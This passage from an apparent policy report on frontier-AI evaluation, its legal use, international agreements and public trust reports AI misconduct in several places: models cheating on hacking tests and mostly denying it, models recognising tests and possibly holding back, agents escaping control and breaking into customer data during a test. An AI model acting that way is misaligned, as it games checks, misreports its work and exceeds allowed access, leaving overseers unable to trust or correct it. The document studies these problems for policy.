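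In a separate set of hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings for two more models. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. On 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, they had run into faults in the virtual machines provided for the test. A stronger model might have found other ways to solve those tasks, so some failures may reflect the equipment as much as the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the Office as one of three members that ran these tests. The work is useful practice for the Office, which can now order its own evaluations as a regulator.

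Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. That result could reasonably have justified a rule setting the limit at 2.5 million, though the institutes warned that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit. AISI has since published evidence of higher success rates on hacking tasks when it allowed more tokens.

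### Writing a common method

CAISI had released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment by February 2026 (NIST, 2026). AISI published its own approach to elicitation, and the two institutes wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs. The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), drew on this work for its first agreed guidance, completed in July 2026.

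NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should then divide the tasks into separate groups, using a handful to explore how the model behaves, typically 70–80% to improve their instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they might tune their instructions to quirks of the final tasks and overestimate the model. They should also keep full logs, including the model version and the code, so that somebody else can repeat the work, and an inspector would need the same records.

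Holding tasks back has a cost. A specialist biology benchmark might have only 100 tasks, which leaves about 25 for the final score. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. The company couldn't tell with any confidence whether the model was above or below a 60% pass mark. It would need about 400 tasks in the final group to reduce the margin to five points either way. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to work out how many tasks they need, but expert questions about pathogens are slow and expensive to write.

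The guidance also covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, which are a small part of what a safety law needs. It leaves out agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and trials that measure how much a model helps people, and it doesn't explain how to interpret results. For the biology model, a benchmark is a reasonable first screen, but a trial with novices would be much better evidence of real help. The network took twenty months from its founding to agree on the easier part. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guidance is expected to focus particularly on agents.

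ISO and IEC, the two best-known international standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI in which national delegations negotiate the text of standards. Their 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, such as who is responsible for risks and how it corrects mistakes. An auditor can certify a company under it without testing a model. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets out what makes a testing laboratory competent. It could help governments decide which evaluators to trust, but it would need adapting for AI because a model may detect that it is being tested.

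### How a published method enters the law

A regulation can set a test by naming a published standard. Drafters usually have to name a particular edition, because otherwise the body that revises the standard could change the law without an official's approval. American federal regulations work this way, so an agency must amend its regulation to adopt a new edition. Similarly, the European Commission must publish a reference to a standard before a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

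The EU code refers to outside methods more loosely, by requiring tests that are at least "state of the art". Its glossary defines this as going "beyond best practice". Under that definition, a developer that fully followed the network's best-practice guidance could still fall short. The AI Office should say whether it would accept the guidance for the tests it covers. The code already gives the network a small role. When companies list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office endorses, and the code names the network as an example.

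SB 53 can make a technical guide binding through a developer's own framework, without requiring legislators to understand the guide. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer writes that it follows CAISI's guide for its automated tests, California's attorney general could sue it for ignoring the guide, even though the federal government meant the guide to be voluntary. But the developer can leave the guide out of its framework or drop it later.

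### How far a law can rely on the results

A test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the biology model guides a novice through a difficult procedure, the company can hardly deny that the model has that ability. If the model fails, that does not prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have written poor instructions or used faulty equipment, or the model may have held back.

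Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests. Some models mention in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to report this. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers can't yet reliably measure how often that happens. A law that treated a low score as proof of safety would protect a company most when the test had failed to detect a dangerous ability.

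Cheating usually raises a model's score. AISI gave five frontier models hacking tasks and found that all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that finds the answers in a forgotten file hasn't shown that it can break into a computer the way evaluators intended, although its resourcefulness is still a concern. Evaluators can find out what happened by reading the transcripts, but under a legal pass mark based on the score alone, the model would count as a skilled hacker.

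Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, came out in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, already lists the original exam as a legacy test. It also lists version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, as legacy and now uses version 4.0. Version 2.0 only came out in November 2025, so a law that named version 2.1 would have been out of date within about a year.

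If a safety law relied on an old benchmark, every new model would exceed the threshold, and the test would stop distinguishing the dangerous ones. Something similar has already happened with tests for biological risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the safety of a release depends on whether the safeguards work. The EU code requires companies to test the safeguards, including under attack, while the network's guidance leaves this for later.

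There are also too few people to do the testing. The EU code makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified outside evaluator, which suggests that such evaluators are scarce. The network aims its guidance partly at "prospective" evaluators, and the French institute has written separate advice for those short of time, computing power and expertise.

More than 100 researchers and other practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are reasonable, but they reduce the number of eligible evaluators, because developers are also the obvious customers for people with these skills.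 Governments could help by paying for evaluators, as Britain does with AISI.

Even a good evaluator needs access to the model. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving AISI access, a few days before its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions that access alone doesn't produce useful results. An evaluator who works inside the company but has only two days to test the model is in a worse position than an outside evaluator who has a month.

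Despite these problems, evaluations can still be a useful basis for law. A dangerous result is a good reason to require safeguards or delay a release, if others can check it from the logs. A reassuring result should carry less weight, and how much less should depend on how hard the company tried to find dangers. A law can reflect this by requiring the company to show that effort and by never treating a low score as a complete defence.

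### Fixed tests or a body that updates them

The main argument for writing a particular test into law is fairness. Developers would know what to expect before they spent heavily on training. Every company would take the same test, and a judge could check the result without choosing between rival experts. Officials would also find it hard to quietly relax the test for a company they liked. The White House's secret tests have few of these advantages.

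A legislature can't replace a benchmark every year, and publishing a benchmark makes it less reliable. Developers could train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of how the models handle new ones. Publication can also be dangerous, and a biology test good enough to use in a law is probably too dangerous to include in its text. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on biological weapons.

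A technical body could keep the tasks secret and replace them when they became too easy. But it might be slow, as the network and Europe's standards bodies have been, or come to depend on the companies for staff and information. Developers would reasonably worry about a test that changed halfway through training. The body could address much of this by publishing a description of each new version, with a few sample tasks, some months before it took effect, and by keeping the power to act faster when a test had clearly stopped working.

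The tasks and the details of elicitation generally belong with such a body, because they change fastest and need the most expertise. A statute or decree can safely set most of the rest: the risk, the evaluator's right to access and enough time, the records a company must keep, and what happens when a model fails. The EU code comes fairly close to this, except that each developer chooses its own tasks and scores. The AI Office could ask its scientific panel to maintain a common set, starting with biology and hacking.

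Setting the pass mark requires both political and technical authority. Elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, should decide how much help to a would-be attacker is too much and state that limit in terms a non-specialist can understand. The technical body can then work out which benchmark score corresponds to that limit. When the benchmark becomes too easy for newer models, the body can choose a harder one and recalculate the score without reopening the political decision.

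## Whether national rules can converge into an international agreement

A country can limit how much dangerous help a model may give, but it can enforce that limit only on companies within its jurisdiction, while people almost everywhere can use the model. In autumn 2026, two groups of governments published texts meant to align their rules more closely. Neither text is legally binding, and the United States and China signed neither.

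### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the first text, which came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The list published by the President of Finland includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. France, Japan, and the co-hosts of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea, had not signed at the launch.

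The Call takes up less than a page and makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

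The word "mandatory" goes further than anything the companies promised in Seoul. But it appears in a request to companies, which can't make a test mandatory for their competitors. Only governments can do that, and the governments that signed the Call haven't promised in it to do so.

The proposed institution is the bigger change. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that finds its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen responds on its own, by adding safeguards or withholding the model. Governments could meet over the same finding under the Call. The text doesn't specify who would declare that a model had crossed the threshold or what the meeting could decide. The leaders ask UN members only to "explore" the idea. Some of them seem serious about it, since Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the next day that he had discussed setting up such an organisation with his counterparts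 (BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)).

The leaders of three of the largest AI companies also briefed the UN Security Council that month. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for worldwide regulation, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

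### The Paris Declaration

Companies did sign the second text, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people took part. In the version that the Dutch government published, developers and governments make several promises that go beyond Seoul:

- Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
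- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- They will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.
- Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

The signatories also discuss how to classify incidents the same way and warn one another quickly. They recognise the danger of "abliteration", altering an open model to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

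The promise about shutdowns is clearly a response to the summer's escapes. It commits a company to having an off switch but not to using it at any particular point. The Paris text also lacks the Seoul companies' promise to withhold a model whose risks stayed above thresholds the companies had set themselves.

Its promise to comply with national standards could matter more, because it ties a voluntary text to legal requirements. But the promise adds little in the European Union, where developers already had to obey the AI Act, or in countries whose authorities have set no standards. The promise on outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gave evaluators two days with a model before the meeting could continue to do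 so.

The list of governments and companies that promised to standardise their test reports changed after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but only the Canadian one includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

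The absences are more serious. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments are on the Paris list. None of the companies on it is Chinese, whereas the Seoul group included one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai.

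### Does the Paris text lack teeth?

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that had wanted something much stronger, said that the declaration lacks real force. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) describes a campaign for "red lines" that CeSIA helped launch in September 2025. The campaign calls for an international political agreement to ban or strictly limit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

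CeSIA is right about the declaration's text. Signatories face no penalty for ignoring it, and no outside body will check compliance. The repository and the common evaluation framework have no deadlines. The declaration also sets no shared risk thresholds, although 27 countries had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to develop them.

An international agreement that carries no penalties can still have practical effects if governments later write it into law. Officials have done this in banking for decades. In civil aviation, they have combined a treaty with standards that a country can openly decline to follow.

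### Banking standards without a treaty

In 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed while owing money to banks in other countries. Central bankers from the leading economies responded by setting up a committee in Basel, Switzerland. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but its standards now shape banking law in most of the world.

The first step toward an international agreement is a common standard. The 1988 Basel accord set one for banks, using a calculation that would give any supervisor the same answer. It required an international bank to fund at least 8% of its risk-weighted lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages at half, so a bank needed 8 million of capital for 100 million of company loans and 4 million for 100 million of mortgages.

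Next, each country writes the standard into its own law. The EU passes legislation, while American regulators use powers that Congress has already given them. A bank that falls short of the standard then breaks national law, and its supervisor in that country can punish it.

The last step is peer review, which the Basel Committee began in 2012. Officials from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel standard and publish a grade. In 2014 reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU paid no fine and kept some of the exceptions the reviewers had criticised.

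Countries adopted the first accord largely because of pressure from the two main financial centres. In 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a joint capital standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks in New York and London. This gave Japan and others good reason to join a common standard that they could help write.

The later history of Basel is a warning for AI. From 2004 the committee let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. In 2013 it gave many banks the same hypothetical portfolio, and their results differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 it agreed on a floor, so that a bank's own model could not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. AI developers now choose their own test tasks and pass marks without any such floor, much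 as the banks once chose their own models.

### Aviation standards under a treaty

International aviation rules are based on the Chicago Convention, a treaty signed in 1944 whose 193 members include the United States and China. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council of 36 countries can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote. The members therefore didn't have to negotiate a new treaty when jet engines arrived.

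A country that can't or won't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a country has 60 days to give notice that it won't change its own rules to match. These notices give pilots and other governments accurate information, and allowing differences lets ICAO adopt a demanding standard without waiting for the most reluctant member.

Since 1999, ICAO has also audited its members. It examines the national aviation authority rather than the airlines, checking, for example, whether the authority has enough trained inspectors. Other countries impose the penalties. After a 2015 audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later imposed a similar restriction. Thailand reinspected its airlines, and in 2017 ICAO withdrew the warning it had issued after the audit.

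### What AI shares with banking and aviation

AI has some of the same advantages. A small number of companies make the most capable models, and they want customers in many countries. The government institutes already run joint tests, so the specialists know one another. An AI accident in one country can hurt people elsewhere, as a bank failure can, so governments have a reason to care about each other's rules.

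The table shows where the three fields differ.

| | Banking | Civil aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common measure | Capital as a share of risk-weighted lending | Detailed technical standards | None; developers choose tasks and pass marks |
| Power of the officials who meet | Most could already bind their banks | National authorities license airlines and aircraft | The EU's AI Office has legal powers; AISI and CAISI do not |
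| Main home countries | Took part from the start | Nearly all are members | The United States and China signed neither autumn text |
| Review of countries | Peer review of national rules | Audits of national authorities | None |
| Cost of staying out | Less access to major financial centres | Lost routes | Very little so far |

Without a common measure, a reviewer couldn't say whether a country's rules met the standard. Common measures can be built, even if they are imperfect. The Basel Committee's 8% minimum capital ratio for banks was a rough compromise that bankers criticised from the beginning. But the committee took fourteen years to reach it, and AI developers now release new models every few weeks.

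It is harder to make staying out of an agreement a disadvantage. A country can enforce its rules on aircraft that land there and on banks that need its permission to operate, but anyone can download an open model from abroad. Governments have more influence over models that companies sell as an online service, since a developer that wants European hospitals and banks as customers can't easily avoid European regulators. That gives the EU some of the power that New York and London had over banks in 1987, though considerably less, because most of the companies are based elsewhere and the EU needs their products.

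### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding, and it is open to countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. To be bound by the convention's duties, a country that has signed must also ratify it, which in the United States normally requires two thirds of the Senate.

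The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires governments to make sure that AI systems' risks to these are assessed and reduced, and that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. If a public authority's software wrongly refused someone a benefit, for example, they could challenge the refusal.

The convention would do much less about the biology model. It sets no capability threshold and requires no test. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or address the risks in some other way. It doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of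 law. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers agents breaking into a company's customer data during a test, but the drafters plainly did not have rogue agents in mind.

The parties to the convention will report to one another on what they have done, and no international court can fine them. The convention is legally binding, unlike the Paris text, but it contains less about the risks of frontier models. A treaty isn't enough if negotiators have to make it vague to get signatures.

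### Washington and Beijing

The American government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Uuk, summarising POLITICO, reports that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", while Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an agreement. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

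That leaves some room for an agreement. Common tests that each country applies through its own law aren't centralised control, and the Americans helped run the joint testing exercises. Trump's government has also blocked models and delayed releases at home, so it seems to object to foreign control of American companies rather than to government control as such. It would be more likely to accept a Basel-style agreement than a new international regulator.

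China has been more welcoming to international institutions, especially ones in which it has a large role. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China generally prefers the United Nations, where developing countries have a voice, to groups of rich democracies. It has also strongly emphasised equal access to AI, which is easier to support publicly than inspections of its own laboratories. China might accept an institution that sets standards and convenes meetings, but it is much less certain that it would let foreign evaluators test an unreleased Chinese model. It is also uncertain whether the United States would allow such tests of American models.

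An agreement without these two countries could cover the models their companies sell abroad, but it couldn't stop either government from letting its developers train dangerous models. Anthropic's argument that a careful company that stops alone will be overtaken would also still apply.

### Britain's compact and the proposed convention

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

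1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows why Burnham thought this was urgent. AISI had written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the business committee and was one of the MPs questioning Burnham, asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator found at the company.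 Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

The four guardrails are close to what governments had endorsed in Paris three weeks earlier, so the main new element is the forum. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's Miami meeting. These will matter more than the guardrails, because "independent experts can check" could mean access to a model for a month or for an afternoon. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham is aiming for agreement at the summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to act sooner. Models will probably have changed a great deal by the time of the summit.

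The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an international convention on AI safety and security, and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. A convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, so it would go further than the compact, which is a political promise by leaders. The G20 cannot make law and its members work by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) likewise thinks Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries' support.

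The G20 has reached a useful agreement of this kind before. In November 2010, its leaders endorsed new Basel banking standards in Seoul and committed to putting them into national law. They could do this because the technical committee had already finished most of the work. For AI, the international network of testing institutes has agreed on guidance only for automated benchmarks. A realistic agreement for 2027 would give the network a deadline for tests of hacking and biological risk, ask each country to write those tests into law, and set up a peer review of the results. This would go well beyond four principles without requiring a ratified treaty.

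### A treaty or mutual recognition of tests

Governments could also cooperate through mutual recognition, in which one country's authority accepts tests already done by another country's authority or approved laboratory. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. Members of the Chicago Convention on aviation similarly accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them are high enough.

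Suppose the biology model's developer wants to sell it in Britain, the EU and South Korea, and each authority wants its own 20 working days, or four weeks, of testing. Running the tests one after another would take twelve weeks. Running them at the same time would require three teams of people who can test a model for biological risk, and such people are scarce. With mutual recognition, one good team could do the work in four weeks, and the three governments could still reach different decisions about the release. This would address much of the industry's complaint about duplicated rules without lowering any country's limit on risk.

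Two or three countries could also start recognising each other's test results without waiting for the United States or China. The EU's AI Act already allows agreements under which approved bodies outside the EU assess high-risk systems, though this doesn't extend to frontier models. Britain and Norway took a preliminary step on 12 November, when their ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They plan to share good practice in testing and evaluation and to make their approaches more "interoperable". But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and neither country agrees to accept the other's results.

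One obstacle is trust in the results. In the joint exercises, institutes that put in different amounts of effort got different scores from the same model. If developers could choose where their models were tested, some would choose the institute that put in the least effort. Countries therefore need common methods, a minimum level of effort and some way to inspect the testers before they recognise each other's results, as was the case with chemicals. Secrecy is another obstacle because an authority can't easily rely on a classified American benchmark that it has never seen.

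The greater limitation is that recognition creates no duty to test. It only makes compliance cheaper in countries that require a test. If the worry is that developers are racing towards models that nobody can control, only an agreement that binds the leading countries would slow them all together. A treaty could also outlast a change of government, which matters when one president signs a convention and the next dismisses the danger.

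A treaty of that kind needs verification, because each country would fear that the other was secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and specialised chips. It would be much harder to work out what a particular centre was computing, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would welcome foreign inspectors trying to do so. Methods for checking this without exposing trade secrets are still immature.

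The two approaches suit different problems, and governments can pursue both at once. Shared tests would make a treaty easier to write, since negotiators would have a threshold that several countries already knew how to measure. For the next year or two, recognition among willing countries looks much more achievable than a treaty. It would improve the testing of models that companies want to sell openly, but leave the race between the two largest AI powers largely unchanged.

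## Whether clear rules raise public trust

Governments that resist binding AI rules usually worry about the cost to industry. Supporters often reply that rules would help industry, because people and companies won't adopt AI they don't trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this argument in November 2026, in the report that listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It wants AI to spread through the British economy, thinks this requires trust, and believes the agents that escaped that summer have damaged that trust. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to POLITICO reporting that Uuk summarises.

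The White House disagrees. At a G20 meeting in September, its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

For a rule to increase adoption through trust, four things have to happen:

1. People learn that the rule exists.
2. They believe that somebody enforces it.
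3. They trust AI more as a result.
4. They use it more because they trust it.

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness means how far the system deserves that reliance. A law that forced a developer to fix a flaw no customer had heard of would make the product more trustworthy without changing anyone's trust. A good advertising campaign could raise trust without improving the product.

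### Do people know about the rules?

The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 83% weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The Czech figure is striking because the EU's AI Act was already in force there, although most of its duties had not yet begun.

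The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Awareness may have grown since then, but most of the newer laws cover what developers must record and whom they must send it to, so ordinary users have little reason to notice them. Users saw no change when the AI Office sent developers its first questions, for example. By contrast, Stan reports that Meta agreed in an August settlement with 51 American attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight, which their families will certainly notice.

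### Do they believe in the enforcement?

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether people agreed with four statements, including "There is adequate regulation of AI" and "The current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe". They found that 43% thought the safeguards were sufficient, but only 17% knew of any rule, so at least 26% of the sample thought the safeguards sufficient without knowing of one. Their answers probably reflect their general feelings towards AI or their government more than their view of any law.

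Americans have little confidence in the likely enforcers of AI rules. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view that had hardly changed since 2023. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Neither poll measured whether people expect, for example, California's attorney general to sue a company that ignores its own safety framework. Still, people who think the government can't regulate AI are unlikely to find a new law very reassuring.

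### Wanting rules is different from trusting AI

Politicians often cite polls showing that the public wants regulation. For example, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% answered "too little".

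These results show that people want rules, but not that rules would make them trust AI more. They may want rules because they distrust AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted AI less were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced forms. Someone who wants a ban might welcome a weaker law and still refuse to use a chatbot.

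Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on the kinds of rules people want. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals and asked them to choose. To isolate the effect of each feature, they randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44%. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much.

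In the same survey, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to say that AI required regulation. This suggests that legislators don't have to win the public's trust before it will support a law. But the experiment measured preferences between rules, so it doesn't show whether the winning proposal would have made anybody more willing to rely on AI.

### What certificates do to trust

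Gillespie and colleagues asked people how rules would affect their trust. Of those surveyed, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed its responsible use. This supports the committee's argument less than it seems to, because nearly every other reassurance scored between 82% and 86%, including staff training and a right to opt out. When people agree this readily with almost everything, their answers are a poor guide to what would change their minds. The only clear exception was assurance by an independent third party, at 74%, a difficult result for those of us inclined to think outside testing is the best evidence of safety.

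Showing people a seal or certificate and seeing how they respond is more informative. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, chosen to match the Swiss population. The researchers described AI systems for low-stakes tasks, such as planning a route, and high-stakes tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or approving a loan. Certification labels increased both trust in the systems and willingness to use them.

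Results were less encouraging in *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), where seals generally had no effect on trust except among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification of the AI system more than any other assurance, although they understood verification seals least.

The two results are compatible if people trust a certificate mostly because they already trust whoever issues it. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) wanted "something centralized", so that companies couldn't make up their own labels. But a government seal might do little to reassure the 63% of American voters who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. It might do more in Norway or Singapore, where most people have at least moderate confidence in their government's own use of AI.

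These studies probably overstate the effect a law would have, because they showed participants the seal instead of leaving them to find out about the rule themselves. Most laws on frontier models don't involve a seal. Being willing to use an imaginary loan system is also very different from applying for a loan.

### Why country comparisons settle little

People in countries with AI laws did not consistently feel better protected in the Melbourne study, though we might expect them to if such laws raised trust. In the study, 33% of Germans and 32% of the French thought their safeguards were adequate, compared with 33% of people in Britain, which had no AI statute. India had the highest figure, 73%, but no comprehensive AI law either. Among EU members, which all have the AI Act, the figure ranged from 23% in Finland to 52% in Latvia.

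Trust in AI itself was also lower in advanced economies (39%), which include most EU members, than in emerging ones (57%). The AI Act may not be the cause, because richer countries differ from poorer ones in age, education, media and how much people expect to gain from new technology. Low trust may also come before a law, if a worried public pushes its legislature to pass one. Surveys in poorer countries often reach people who are better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and those people tend to trust AI more everywhere.

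Following the same countries over time removes some of these differences. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in 2022 and again in 2024, after the EU had passed its act. The average view of whether safeguards were adequate didn't change, but in Germany the share who thought they were adequate fell from 41% to 31%. The law may have prevented a larger fall, since chatbots had become popular in the meantime and given people new things to worry about, but these figures provide no evidence that it reassured anyone.

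The study also found a strong correlation across individuals between believing that the safeguards were adequate and trusting AI (0.67, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In its statistical model, "institutional" factors were by far the most important predictor of trust, but that category combined views of the law with confidence in companies, universities and governments to use AI well. Liking AI may also lead people to assume that somebody has it under control.

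New York's law offers a better opportunity, since it takes effect in January 2027. Researchers could survey a group of people in New York and another in a neighbouring state, then survey the same people again after the law takes effect. They would also need to ask respondents whether they had heard of the law, because otherwise a finding of no change would be hard to interpret.

### Do people need to trust AI to use it?

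In the Melbourne study, 66% of people used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least 20% of the sample did both. This can be reasonable, as when a student uses a chatbot to draft an essay plan and checks the facts afterwards.

American use has also grown quickly without a federal law on frontier AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, so greater trust may have contributed to the increase, but usefulness and price are at least as likely to explain it.

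The committee has a stronger case for hospitals, banks and government offices, where a mistake could be serious and someone must justify the purchase. A hospital's purchasing manager may well read a certificate that a patient would never see. But the surveys and experiments here are almost entirely about individuals, and organisations may not respond in the same way.

### A model of users, developers and regulators

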